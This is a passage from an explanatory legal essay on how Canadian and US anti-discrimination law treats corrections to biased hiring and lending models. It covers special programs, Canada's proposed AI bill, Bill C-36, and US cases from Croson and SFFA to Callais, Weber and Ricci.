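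In *Roberts et al. v. Ontario et al* (1994), the Ontario Court of Appeal disagreed by two to one. The majority held that section 14 blocks discrimination claims by people the program was not designed to benefit. But a restriction that discriminates on a prohibited ground against someone the program was designed to benefit must have a rational connection to the program. The majority found no such connection. Ontario had set the age limit to keep the number of clients small and save money, and had not shown that younger people had a greater need for the aids or less access to them. The Court struck down the limit for vision aids.

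The Supreme Court of Canada drew a similar distinction under the Charter in *Alliance*, 24 years later. *Roberts* also addresses corrections made on a limited budget. Suppose the company can't afford many extra interviews, so it wants to use the 64 cut-off only for members of B under 35. Under the Ontario guide, financial limits alone don't excuse the company from justifying this restriction. The company could defend the age limit if it had evidence that the model underrated younger members of B in particular. The guide confirms that an organisation may help only part of a disadvantaged group, and cites a court that upheld a disability benefit for people with more serious impairments.

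The age limit in *Roberts* was explicit, but a model can produce a similar restriction that nobody wrote. In the previous section's example, a single cut-off for B helped men in B far more than women in B. The Ontario guide reports that in *Ball v. Ontario* the Tribunal held special programs to the same non-discrimination standard as other services, so they may not discriminate against the people they serve. Women in B could therefore bring a claim against the company, but they would still have to show that the gap was connected to their sex.

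### "Biased output"

In June 2022 the federal government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. The Act would have applied to businesses that designed, developed, supplied or operated AI systems in international or interprovincial trade, including vendors and the employers who used their models. It would not have applied to federal government institutions.

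Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2022) reproduces the text. An output could be generated content, a decision, a recommendation or a prediction. It was a "biased output" if it "adversely differentiates, directly or indirectly and without justification, in relation to an individual" on a ground listed in the Canadian Human Rights Act. The definition also covered combinations of grounds, so it would have recognised the low interview rate for B's women as a possible bias of its own. Outputs were exempt if their "purpose and effect" were to prevent, eliminate or reduce a group's disadvantages related to those grounds. (Colorado's 2024 AI law contained a similar exemption.)

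The bill would have required those responsible for a "high-impact" system to take measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risk of biased output, to monitor whether the measures worked, and to publish a description of them. It did not forbid biased output itself. Later regulations were to define "high-impact". A company that broke these rules would have risked a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater, although it could have avoided conviction by proving due diligence.

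The original hiring model differentiates indirectly, because it favours applicants from western postal codes and most of A lives there. Whether it does so "without justification" depends on why the gap exists. The company has little justification if living in the west is unrelated to how well someone does the job, but a better argument if the scores reflect experience that the job requires. The corrected model differentiates directly, through its separate cut-offs, so the company would need the exception or a justification.

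The exception could have protected the company only under the bill's own rules on AI systems, because the definition applied only to those rules. The applicant from A could still have filed a human rights complaint, and the company would then have had to show that it was running a special program.

### What "effect" would have changed

Much of the exception copied section 16 almost word for word, but it was stricter about results and covered more kinds of help. Section 16 applies to programs "designed" to reduce disadvantage, while the bill required the output to have both that purpose and that effect. The bill also dropped the requirement that the help come through better opportunities in areas such as employment and services.

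On this point, section 16 is closer to the Charter test in *Kapp*, which depends on purpose. Suppose the company chooses a new target for its model because it honestly and reasonably believes this will help B, but B's selection rate falls from 15% to 14%. The company could still argue that it had designed a special program under section 16, as long as it responded once it saw the result. Under the bill, the exception would not have applied because the change did not have the required effect. The company would have had to argue that its outputs were justified or did not adversely differentiate.

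A developer who wanted the exception would therefore have had to measure results for B and decide which results mattered. The separate cut-offs raise B's interviews from 30 to 54, but if managers then reject all 24 additional candidates, B gains interviews but no jobs. The bill didn't say whether more interviews alone would qualify for the exception. Qualifying would have been harder for a vendor, because a correction that helps B at one employer may do nothing at another with different applicants.

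A good argument for requiring an effect is that 24 people from A lose interviews, which is hard to defend if B gains nothing. The main argument against, which persuaded the Court in *Kapp*, is that a new program has no results yet. This is less of a problem for a statistical model than for a salmon fishery, because a developer can run a corrected model on last year's applicants and see who would have got an interview, whereas a government can't rerun a past fishing season under new rules. But old records don't show how people would have performed in jobs they never got, so this test can establish an effect on interviews much more easily than an effect on careers.

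The exception also applied to outputs, whereas section 16 applies to programs. Rejecting the applicant with 71 points reduces disadvantage only because it frees an interview for someone from B. If a court had examined each output separately, the exception would have protected the interviews offered to applicants from B, which nobody in B would complain about, but not the rejections. A court would probably have avoided this result by considering the outputs together, but the definition didn't require it to.

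### Generated text and images

The definition covered generated content, but only content that differentiates "in relation to an individual". Suppose an employer uses a language model to turn managers' notes into reference letters, and the model writes weaker letters for women than for men with identical notes. Each weak letter disadvantages a particular woman, so the definition covers it. The developer might instruct the model to start every letter with concrete achievements. Because that instruction applies to everyone, the developer probably wouldn't need the exception. An instruction to strengthen only women's letters would be different, because it deliberately treats the sexes differently. To show an instruction's effect, the developer could give the model the same notes under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the letters before and after adding the instruction.

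Suppose someone asks an image generator for ten surgeons and gets ten men. The picture may reinforce a stereotype, but it is hard to name an individual it treats worse than another. On a literal reading of the bill, neither this picture nor a corrected one with five women is biased output, so a developer wouldn't have needed the exception. If a court had read "individual" loosely enough to include women who see such pictures, a developer relying on the exception would have had to show that the corrected pictures reduce women's disadvantage, which would be very hard to prove for any one picture. Section 16 doesn't clearly cover the correction either, because a picture of a woman surgeon doesn't obviously improve anyone's opportunities in employment or services.

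### Who decides what is justified?

The bill didn't define "justification" but left the federal cabinet to decide by regulation what counted. A developer reading the bill in 2022 couldn't tell whether predictive accuracy would justify the gap between 30% and 15%, or whether the company would also have to show that no fairer model was available. The regulations might also have differed from how human rights tribunals decide whether a practice is discriminatory, so one regulator might have accepted a model that another found discriminatory.

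A witness before a parliamentary committee complained that the Act "lacks substance on bias" and on systemic harms, and that it denied independent oversight (testimony on openparliament.ca). The complaint about systemic harms is partly justified, because bias often shows up only in group figures. A single rejection doesn't reveal that group B's interview rate is half of group A's. The Act defined bias in terms of individuals, though its duty to assess risks might have led developers to look at group figures anyway. The bill allowed the minister to appoint an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner from among the senior officials of the minister's own department. The minister could pass information to the Canadian Human Rights Commission, but the bill gave that commission no power to enforce the Act.

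### After the bill

Bill C-27 died when the government ended the parliamentary session in January 2025, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36*. In June 2026 the government introduced a successor, Bill C-36, which would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada’s Federal Private-Sector Privacy Law* notes that the new bill has no equivalent of the AI Act or its bias-mitigation requirements, although it requires organisations to explain some automated decisions. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *Proposed Bill C-36, Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* criticises the bill for failing to deal with well-documented harms from AI. As of August 2026, the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) listed no debate beyond first reading.

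Companies that correct their models must therefore still rely on the rules on special programs, which allow fairly broad data collection. Under section 16(3) of the federal Act, it is not discriminatory to collect information about a protected ground if the organisation intends to use it in adopting or carrying out a special program. According to the Ontario commission's guide, organisations may collect such data to monitor and address discrimination, and the collection can itself qualify as a special program. Organisations should tell people why they want the data and how they will use it, and should use data collected for a special program only for that program.

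The guide generally favours anonymous, voluntary surveys. If the company surveyed its applicants and later its interviewees, it could estimate both selection rates without knowing anyone's identity. But fairness constraints and separate cut-offs require knowing each person's group. The guide lets organisations choose the method that works best for them, so it doesn't rule out named records. In *Horne*, the Tribunal rejected a complaint about the union's questionnaire, which asked applicants about race, disability and other grounds, because answering was voluntary. But if 50 of B's 200 applicants skip the question, the company can't tell that the 64 cut-off applies to them.

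Privacy law may still restrict a practice that human rights law permits. Gowling WLG's *From CPPA (Bill C-27) to PPCDA (Bill C-36)* (2026) shows that Bill C-36 would treat information revealing racial or ethnic origin as sensitive and count inferences about a person as personal information. A Canadian lender that estimated customers' race from their surnames and addresses, as some US lenders do, would probably be handling sensitive information even if it never asked about race. The bill would cover job applicants' data at federally regulated employers such as banks. For most other employers, it refers only to information they handle in the course of commercial activities.

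An organisation would normally need express consent, according to Osler's *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026). It could proceed without consent if it had a legitimate interest that outweighed any reasonably foreseeable harm to the individual, if a reasonable person would expect the use, and if the purpose was not to influence the individual's behaviour or decisions. It would also have to do a privacy impact assessment and take steps to reduce the risks. A bank could plausibly argue that preventing discrimination is a legitimate interest, but it is less clear that applicants would expect a model to use their race to set their cut-off. Even with consent, the purpose would have to be appropriate, which depends partly on whether a less intrusive method would work as well at a similar cost. Testing a model on anonymised records should be easier to defend, because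 the bill would not apply to anonymised information.

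## What did SFFA and Callais leave of race-conscious government action?

An American city that set the 72 and 64 cut-offs could not rely on any counterpart to section 15(2) of the Charter. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states, including their cities and school boards, from denying anyone "the equal protection of the laws". The Supreme Court now applies the same test to every racial classification, whether the government wants to help a minority or harm it.

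### How strict scrutiny treats good intentions

Most government rules survive an equal protection challenge if they are rationally related to a legitimate aim, and the challenger has to show that they aren't. Under strict scrutiny, the government must instead prove that it has a compelling interest and that its use of race is narrowly tailored, meaning that it fits that interest closely and goes no further than necessary.

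In 1983 Richmond, Virginia, began requiring its main building contractors to pass at least 30% of the value of each contract to minority-owned firms. About half of Richmond's residents were Black, but minority firms had received less than 1% of the city's main contracts. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989). It held that Richmond needed a "strong basis in evidence" that discrimination had occurred in its own construction industry, and couldn't rely on discrimination in society at large. The Court gave little weight to the comparison with the general population, because most residents aren't qualified to run a construction firm. The city also hadn't based the 30% figure on any injury it had measured, and the rule covered Aleuts although nobody had shown that Richmond had ever discriminated against an Aleut contractor.

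In *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995), the Court extended the same test, strict scrutiny, to the federal government. Adarand had made the lowest bid for the guardrails on a federal highway project in Colorado. It lost the work because the main contractor earned a bonus for hiring firms owned by disadvantaged people. The rules presumed that members of certain racial groups were disadvantaged. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether this was lawful under strict scrutiny.

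Our city's interview rates of 30% and 15% are better evidence than Richmond had, because they compare people who applied. But they don't show that anybody discriminated. If the city discovered that its own managers had marked B's members down for the same work, it could argue that it was remedying discrimination it had identified. A court would then ask why the city didn't discard the biased ratings, since doing so would not require a separate rule for each race.

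### The exception for universities

Universities used to have more freedom to consider race in admissions. In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), the Supreme Court barred a medical school from reserving 16 of its 100 places for minority students, but Justice Powell thought the educational value of a diverse student body could justify giving race some weight. A majority adopted his view in *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003) and upheld a law school's policy of treating race as one factor in an individual review of each applicant.

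A city that used cut-offs of 72 for A and 64 for B would probably have lost even in 2003, when the Court decided *Grutter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Race-Conscious Admissions and Equal Protection in Higher Education* (2024), a guide for members of Congress, contrasts that case with *Gratz v. Bollinger*, decided at the same time. In *Gratz*, the Court struck down an undergraduate system that automatically gave minority applicants 20 points, a fifth of what they needed for admission. The city's cut-offs have the same effect as a single cut-off of 72 with eight extra points for everyone in B. *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023) later ended a subtler use of race in admissions.

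### SFFA step by step

Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to racial preferences, sued Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Harvard's readers could consider race when they gave an applicant an overall score, and race was one of four facts listed for each applicant when the admissions committee made its final cuts. North Carolina's readers could treat race as a "plus". Neither university used a quota or a fixed bonus. The Fourteenth Amendment binds North Carolina directly because it is a public university. Harvard is private, but it receives federal money, so Title VI of the Civil Rights Act holds it to the same standard on race.

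Six justices ruled against both universities. The universities' goals included training future leaders, exposing students to diverse viewpoints and improving understanding between races. Chief Justice Roberts thought these goals worthy but too vague for a court to review, since no judge could tell when a university had trained enough leaders. The racial categories also fitted the goals badly. A university that counted all Asian students together could admit many East Asians and hardly any South Asians without noticing a loss of diversity.

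The Court then objected that race worked against some applicants, because universities have a limited number of places and favoring one applicant disadvantages another. A lower court had found that Harvard's use of race reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1%. The majority also said that the universities, by valuing race for the viewpoints it brings, relied on the stereotype that people of one race think alike.

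Finally, neither program had an end point. The majority in *Grutter* had expected racial preferences to become unnecessary within 25 years, but 20 years later the universities could not name an end date or a level of diversity at which they would stop. The Court noticed that the share of minority students changed little from year to year, and thought this looked like racial balancing, which earlier cases had forbidden.

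A fairness constraint avoids some of these objections but is open to others. The gap between two selection rates is easy to measure, and the city could promise to stop correcting when the gap closed. But a city that aims for equal rates has adopted a numerical racial target, which is what the Court means by balancing. The more precisely a developer defines the goal to meet the demand for measurable objectives, the more it resembles one that the Constitution forbids.

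The Court listed only two interests that its precedents had accepted as compelling outside university admissions: preventing imminent and serious danger in prisons, such as a race riot, and remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. The Congressional Research Service notes that Harvard and North Carolina didn't claim to be remedying their own past discrimination, so the decision doesn't show how such a claim would fare. The Court also did not address admissions at military academies or formally overrule *Grutter*, though Justice Thomas thought it had overruled *Grutter* in substance.

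Universities may still consider an applicant's account of how race has affected their life. They must judge the applicant's "experiences as an individual", and may not use essays to rebuild the system the Court struck down. By the same reasoning, a city whose application form asks about overcoming obstacles could give credit to an applicant who describes persevering through racial harassment, but it could not use the answers to identify who belongs to B and then raise all their scores.

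The three dissenting justices argued that the Constitution had never required governments to ignore race. Justice Sotomayor pointed out that the Congress that proposed the Fourteenth Amendment also passed laws specifically to help Black Americans. Justice Jackson imagined two applicants to North Carolina whose families had lived in the state since the university's founding. One is white and would be the seventh generation of his family to graduate there. The other is Black and would be the first, because the university had excluded his ancestors. Jackson asked why the university may value the first applicant's family history but must discount the second's.

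The majority's passage on essays partly answers this, since the Black applicant can write about his family. But it lets the university credit him only for what he has made of that history. The dissenters thought the exclusion itself was a reason to act, and that ignoring race while its effects persist would prolong them. Their reasoning is close to the reasoning behind substantive equality in Canada. It is harder to see how a court could use their approach to decide when a preference had gone on long enough.

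### Can a civil rights statute require a government to use race?

The Court's short list created a problem for governments that use race because they think a civil rights statute requires it. The Court addressed this problem in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting case.

About a third of Louisiana's population is Black, and one of the six congressional districts on its 2022 map had a Black majority. A federal judge found that the map probably violated section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which forbids voting practices that give a racial group "less opportunity" than others to elect the representatives it prefers. Louisiana therefore drew a new map with a second majority-Black district, which stretched some 250 miles across the state because the legislature also wanted to protect prominent Republicans. Other voters then sued, arguing that the new map itself discriminated by race.

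For more than 30 years, the Court had assumed without deciding that compliance with the Voting Rights Act could justify using race. In April 2026, six justices held that compliance with section 2, "as properly construed", can be a compelling interest. The majority still struck down Louisiana's map, because it concluded that section 2 had not required a second majority-Black district. It did call the state's attempt to satisfy the judge's ruling understandable. A government that uses race to comply with a statute may therefore have no defence if a higher court later reads the statute more narrowly, even if the government was following a judge's view of the law.

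Justice Alito, writing for the majority, explained section 2 using a hypothetical map-drawing program, since most states now draw their maps by computer. The program works from the state's chosen criteria, such as compact districts, safe seats for incumbents or an advantage for one party, all of which are permissible because none is racial. Minority voters are entitled to whatever chance of electing their candidate such a program gives them, and "nothing less and nothing more". If the program produced many maps with majority-minority districts and the state rejected them all without a legitimate reason, a court could infer discrimination.

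People who sue under section 2 must now, among other things, offer an alternative map that is drawn without using race and achieves all the state's legitimate goals, including its partisan ones. They must also show that voters divide by race in a way that party loyalty doesn't explain. The majority tied this reading to the limits of Congress's power to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which protects voting rights. The amendment forbids only purposeful discrimination, so in the majority's view Congress can't enforce it by prohibiting "mere disparate impact".

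Justice Kagan, dissenting for three justices, imagined a compact, circular district that is 90% Black in a state that is otherwise 90% white. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and adds each to a white district, so Black voters cannot elect anyone they prefer. She considered this the classic violation of section 2. But under the new test, the state can say it wanted six safe Republican seats. If Black residents mostly vote for Democrats, no alternative map can both achieve that goal and keep the circle whole, so their claim fails.

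Kagan also argued that the majority had reversed a decision that belonged to Congress. The Court had read an intent requirement into section 2 in 1980, and Congress amended the section two years later to remove it. In *Allen v. Milligan*, three years before *Callais*, the Court confirmed that the section depends on effects. The majority replied that it still didn't require proof of intent, only circumstances that strongly suggest it. Those standards differ in principle, but in a state where race and party preference are closely correlated, a legislature can usually defeat the inference of intent by naming a partisan goal.

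### What Callais means outside voting

The Court's narrow reading of section 2 in *Callais* depends on that section's wording and on Congress's power to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, so the decision is not a ruling against disparate-impact law in general. Title VII has different wording, and for private employers it rests on Congress's power to regulate commerce, which isn't limited to preventing intentional discrimination. Kagan thought the only holding about the Fourteenth Amendment was an old one, that a court may not draw race-based districts without a compelling interest.

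Courts could still extend the reasoning of *Callais* to other statutes, but only by analogy. If a statute against disparities pushes governments to use race, a court may decide to read it narrowly too, especially where it binds a state as an employer. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on Title VII shows that the executive branch is already willing to question disparate-impact liability in employment.

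The city might instead argue that it has a compelling interest in complying with Title VII. The Court has added only compliance with section 2 to its list of compelling interests. Even if the Court added compliance with Title VII, the city would have to show that the statute required separate cut-offs, but Title VII expressly forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race.

### Neutral criteria chosen for racial reasons

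Suppose the city drops separate cut-offs and looks for a better model instead. No version of the model uses anyone's race as an input, but the city picks the one that advances more people from B. Courts have considered a similar choice in disputes over selective public schools.

Thomas Jefferson High School, known as TJ, is a highly ranked science and technology school in Virginia. In 2019, 71.5% of its students were Asian American. In 2020, it admitted so few Black students that the school district reported the number only as ten or fewer. The school board replaced the entrance tests with a system that offered each middle school in the area places equal to 1.5% of its eighth-grade class. Applicants competed on grades, essays and "experience factors" such as low family income. The evaluators didn't know applicants' names or race. In the first year, Asian Americans received 54.36% of the offers,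 down from between 65% and 75% in the previous five years.

A group of parents sued, and a district court struck the policy down. The Fourth Circuit reversed by two to one in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023). Someone who challenges a neutral policy under the Fourteenth Amendment must show both that it falls more heavily on one race and that the government intended this. The majority measured the burden by comparing racial groups' success rates. It found that the policy did not burden Asian Americans more than others, because they made up 48.59% of applicants and received a larger share of the offers. The majority refused to compare Asian Americans' results with those of earlier years, because that would turn the results of any previous policy into a quota.

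On intent, the majority relied on *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), in which the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans although almost all of them were men. Under *Feeney*, a government intentionally discriminates only if it acts "because of" the harm to a group, and knowing that harm will follow isn't enough. The majority found no evidence that the board wanted fewer Asian American students. Judge Heytens added that the Supreme Court had told officials for decades to try race-neutral methods before racial ones. In *Croson*, for example, it told Richmond that it could make contracts easier for small firms of every race to win. Heytens wrote that declaring those methods suspect as well would be a "judicial bait-and-switch".

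Judge Rushing, in dissent, focused on the change in offers, which had fallen by 26% for Asian American students and risen for every other group. She thought the board had intended to alter the school's racial make-up in this way. In her view, a government that sets out to balance races has a discriminatory purpose even if it acts without ill will.

The Fourth Circuit decided the case five weeks before *SFFA*. Virginia and 20 Other States (2023) then urged the Supreme Court to take it, citing the statement in *SFFA* that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". The Court was warning universities not to use essays "or other means" to continue racial preferences. That warning clearly covers a disguised preference, but it is less clear that it covers a policy under which evaluators do not know anyone's race.

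The First Circuit faced the same issue in *Boston Parent Coalition for Academic Excellence v. School Committee for the City of Boston*. During the pandemic, Boston suspended the test for its three selective schools and allocated 80% of places by postal area, ranking applicants within each area by grades. The white share of places fell from 40% to 31%, and the Asian share from 21% to 18%. The First Circuit upheld the plan in December 2023, after *SFFA*, although two committee members had exchanged text messages disparaging white residents. As in the Virginia case, the judges found no unlawful burden on groups that were still doing comparatively well.

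The Supreme Court declined to hear the Virginia case in February 2024 and the Boston case that December. Neither refusal set a precedent. Justices Alito and Thomas dissented both times. In the Virginia case, Alito described a hypothetical school where 15% of the students are Black but most of the basketball players are Black. The coach is ordered to make the team whiter and removes several Black players on a neutral pretext. Alito argued that, under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, those players would have no claim as long as Black students still held more than 15% of the places on the team.

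### May the city choose a model for its demographic effects?

Suppose the city tests several race-blind models that predict job performance equally well, and adopts one that interviews 224 people from A (28%) and 46 from B (23%). A gets 16 fewer interviews than under the original model, but its members are still interviewed at a higher rate than B's. Under the Fourth Circuit's test, A's claim would fail at the first step, whatever the city intended. The city could apparently keep choosing models that favour B until the two rates were equal.

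Alito's example shows why this test is too generous, since it lets a government deliberately harm a group that is doing well. But the old model's 240 interviews aren't a fair baseline either. *Callais* suggests using the result that the government's permissible criteria would have produced. If nearly all the equally accurate models interview about 240 people from A, the city needs to explain why it chose an outlier. But if their results vary widely, it is much harder for anyone in A to say they lost an interview because of race.

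The city is also in a weaker position than the school board on intent. The TJ board rejected every proposal for which it had racial projections and adopted a policy for which it had none. A city that compares models by their selection rates has racial projections when it chooses. In *Callais*, the US Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny because Louisiana's "underlying goal was racial", although the map assigned voters to districts by where they lived. A challenger would argue that a city that picked a model to help B also had a racial goal.

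The city could reply that Louisiana drew its lines around Black residents to reach a target of more than 50%, while the city only chose among models that ignore race. That reply is fairly strong if the city dropped a feature because it didn't predict job performance and then found that B did better, but much weaker if the city kept adjusting the model until B reached 27%.

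## What may a private US employer or lender do?

The Fourteenth Amendment doesn't bind a private company that uses the 72 and 64 cut-offs, and Title VI, the statute used to sue Harvard in *SFFA*, applies only to recipients of federal money. The applicant from A with 71 points would therefore sue an employer without federal funding under Title VII or section 1981, a federal statute against race discrimination in private contracts. A rejected borrower could sue under section 1981 or the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

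*SFFA* can still influence how courts read these statutes. Title VI forbids discrimination "on the ground of" race, and Title VII forbids it "because of" race. Justice Gorsuch argued in a concurrence that the two phrases mean the same thing, which would make an employer's use of race as a "plus" factor as unlawful as a university's. The majority did not discuss employment, and older Supreme Court decisions that let employers give some preferences remain in force. But according to HR Dive (2026), workplace experts and attorneys expected the ruling to have a chilling effect on employers too.

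### A grant contest for Black women

Congress passed the first version of section 1981 in 1866 to give formerly enslaved people the same right to make contracts as white citizens. People of any race can now sue under it, and opponents of racial preferences have used it against programs for minorities.

The Fearless Fund, an investment firm in Atlanta, ran a contest that awarded $20,000 grants to small businesses owned by Black women. The American Alliance for Equal Rights challenged the contest under section 1981. In June 2024 the Eleventh Circuit ordered the fund to stop the contest while the case continued. Arnold & Porter's *The Eleventh Circuit's Fearless Fund Decision* (2024) reports that the court split two to one and reversed a lower court.

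Much depended on the contest's terms, because a gift is not a contract. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the court held that a grant program is a contract if winners must cooperate with promotional campaigns or agree to arbitrate disputes. It also held that limiting the grants by race was probably unlawful even if the fund wanted to remedy a manifest racial disparity, because the contest completely excluded business owners of other races. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Black-Women-Only Grant Program Likely Violates Federal Law, Isn't Protected by First Amendment* quotes the court's conclusion that the fund was unlikely to succeed in arguing that the First Amendment protected its choice of whom to support.

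The ruling was preliminary, and Patterson Belknap's *Fearless Fund Decision May Impact Race-Based Grantmaking* (2024) notes that it binds courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The fund settled later that year and ended its grant contest, so there was no final judgment. But if a grant with a few conditions is a contract, a job or a loan certainly is too.

Section 1981 covers only intentional discrimination. If A and B are racial groups, the applicant from A could therefore challenge the separate cut-offs under it, but B's members could challenge the original gap of 30% to 15% only if they could prove that somebody intended the gap.

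### When an employer may prefer a group

Title VII allows some preferences. In the 1970s, Kaiser Aluminum and a union reserved at least half the places in a training program for Black workers. At the plant, 1.83% of skilled craftworkers were Black, compared with 39% of the local labour force, and the preference was to last until the two figures roughly matched. Brian Weber, a white worker, sued after the program rejected him and accepted Black colleagues with less seniority.

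The Supreme Court upheld Kaiser's program in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). *Race-Aware Algorithms* lists the features that persuaded the Court. The program shared Title VII's purpose of breaking down old patterns of segregation. It did not "unnecessarily trammel" white workers' interests, because nobody lost a job and white workers could still get places in the program. It was also temporary, and Kaiser did not intend it to maintain a fixed racial balance.

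*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) extended this to sex and to an individual promotion. A California county agency had no women among its 238 skilled craft workers when Paul Johnson and Diane Joyce applied for a road dispatcher job. Both were qualified, and Johnson had scored 75 in an interview to Joyce's 73. The agency chose Joyce under a plan that let managers consider sex where women were significantly underrepresented. The Court upheld the decision, requiring a "manifest imbalance" in a job that had traditionally excluded the group but not proof that the employer had discriminated in the past. A private employer therefore needs less evidence than Richmond did under the Constitution.

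The company with the hiring model might meet several of these conditions. Group A still gets 216 of the 270 interviews, and the company could drop the cut-offs once group B's share of the workforce had recovered. But it would need workforce figures, because a gap in interview rates doesn't show that B is underrepresented in the job. For skilled work, the company would have to compare B's share of the workforce with B's share of the people who have the necessary skills.

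Separate cut-offs may also violate section 703(l) of Title VII, which Congress added in 1991. It forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of "employment related tests" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to "race-norming", in which government employment offices ranked job-seekers only against others of their own race. The company might argue that a model's score isn't a test, since the applicants never sat one and the statute doesn't define the word. It might also cite the 1991 Act's provision preserving lawful affirmative action. Neither argument looks safe, because section 703(l) explicitly prohibits different cut-offs.

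This contrasts oddly with *Johnson*. An employer with a valid plan may apparently choose a woman with 73 points over a man with 75, but may not add two points to the woman's score. The distinction makes some sense because the agency's managers considered both candidates' records and treated sex as one factor among several, whereas a bonus or a lower cut-off applies automatically to everyone in the group. Letting a model decide whom to interview is much closer to applying a bonus or a lower cut-off.

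### Are Weber and Johnson still safe to rely on?

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, published guidelines in 1979 on when employers could adopt such plans, and voted to withdraw them on 29 June 2026. The EEOC (2026) said the guidelines conflicted with Title VII's text and with Supreme Court decisions giving every individual the same protection. DirectEmployers (2026) reports that the withdrawal took effect a week later, without public consultation.

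Title VII protects employers who rely in good faith on the EEOC's written guidance, so a company that followed the guidelines used to have a defence even if a court later found its plan unlawful. The law firm Littler notes that withdrawing the guidelines removed this defence but didn't reverse *Weber* or *Johnson*. A group of former officials made the same point in a statement reported by FindLaw, and warned that the change would only expose employers to more legal risk.

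*US federal* (Djuric, 2026) reports that the EEOC relied partly on *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, sued the state agency she worked for after it gave a promotion she wanted to a lesbian and then gave her existing job to a gay man. Because she belonged to a majority group, the lower courts required her to show "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this extra requirement because Title VII does not distinguish between majority and minority plaintiffs.

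After *Ames*, the applicant from A has to prove no more than an applicant from B would. But the case was about the evidence a plaintiff needs and did not involve an affirmative action plan, so the EEOC draws a broader conclusion from it than the Court did. The better argument against *Weber* is that it relied heavily on Title VII's purpose, while today's Court pays more attention to the text, and "because of such individual's race" contains no exception for good intentions. In *Weber*'s favor, Congress rewrote large parts of Title VII in 1991 without overturning *Weber* or *Johnson*. Lower courts must follow both decisions until the Supreme Court overrules them, but an employer that adopts a new plan now risks being the defendant when it does.

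### The firefighters' exam

An employer might also want to drop a test because of its results, without then giving anyone preference. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the Supreme Court's main decision on this. The employer was a city, but the Court decided the case under Title VII, so its reasoning applies to private firms too.

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consultant $100,000 to design them. The consultant interviewed serving officers, rode along with them and surveyed their work, including extra minority firefighters so that the exams wouldn't unintentionally favour white candidates. Each three-person panel for the oral exam had two minority members. Candidates had three months to study from a list of sources. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, spent more than $1,000 to buy the books and have a neighbour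 read them onto tape, and said he studied 8 to 13 hours a day.

On the lieutenant exam, 58.1% of white candidates passed, compared with 31.6% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. On the captain exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates. The impact ratios therefore ranged from 0.34 to 0.59. All ten people eligible for the eight vacant lieutenant posts were white, as were seven of the nine eligible for captain.

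Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. The city's civil service board split two to two on whether to approve them, so nobody was promoted. Ricci and 17 other firefighters who had passed, all but one of them white, sued for disparate treatment. The city answered that it had only been trying to avoid liability for disparate impact. The district court accepted this defense and added that the city had treated everyone alike by throwing out all the results.

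The Supreme Court disagreed by five to four. The majority held that the city had rejected the results "solely because the higher scoring candidates were white", and that this was disparate treatment unless the city had a valid defence, however benevolent its aim. But Title VII also forbids unjustified disparate impact. The firefighters argued that an employer may never discriminate intentionally to avoid disparate impact, or at least may do so only when it is actually violating the disparate-impact rules. The majority thought the first position disregarded the ban on disparate impact and the second would nearly halt voluntary compliance. The city argued that good faith should be enough, but the majority feared that employers would then discard sound tests at the slightest disparity, which would amount to a quota system.

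The Court instead borrowed a standard from constitutional cases such as *Croson*. An employer may take race-based action to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. New Haven's pass rates were enough to start a disparate-impact case against the city but not to win one. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it was refusing an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity.

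The city had neither. It never asked for the consultant's technical report on the exams. It suggested that counting the oral exam for 70% of the score instead of 40% would have made three Black candidates eligible, but couldn't show that this was an equally good way to choose officers. The majority added that changing the weights might well have violated section 703(l), and that rounding everyone's scores to create more ties would have violated it if the city had done so after seeing the results in order to raise minority candidates' positions.

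In dissent, Justice Ginsburg thought the city had good reason to doubt a selection process that relied so heavily on a written exam, and that the successful candidates had no vested right to promotion.

An impact ratio of 0.5 is therefore a reason for a company with a finished hiring model to investigate, but it isn't enough to justify throwing out applicants' scores. To do that, the company would need strong evidence that the scores don't predict job performance, or that another model would serve it as well with a smaller gap between groups.

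### How far does Ricci reach?

The majority also wrote that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before giving a test, how to design it to "provide a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race". Lawyers disagree about how much freedom this gives employers.

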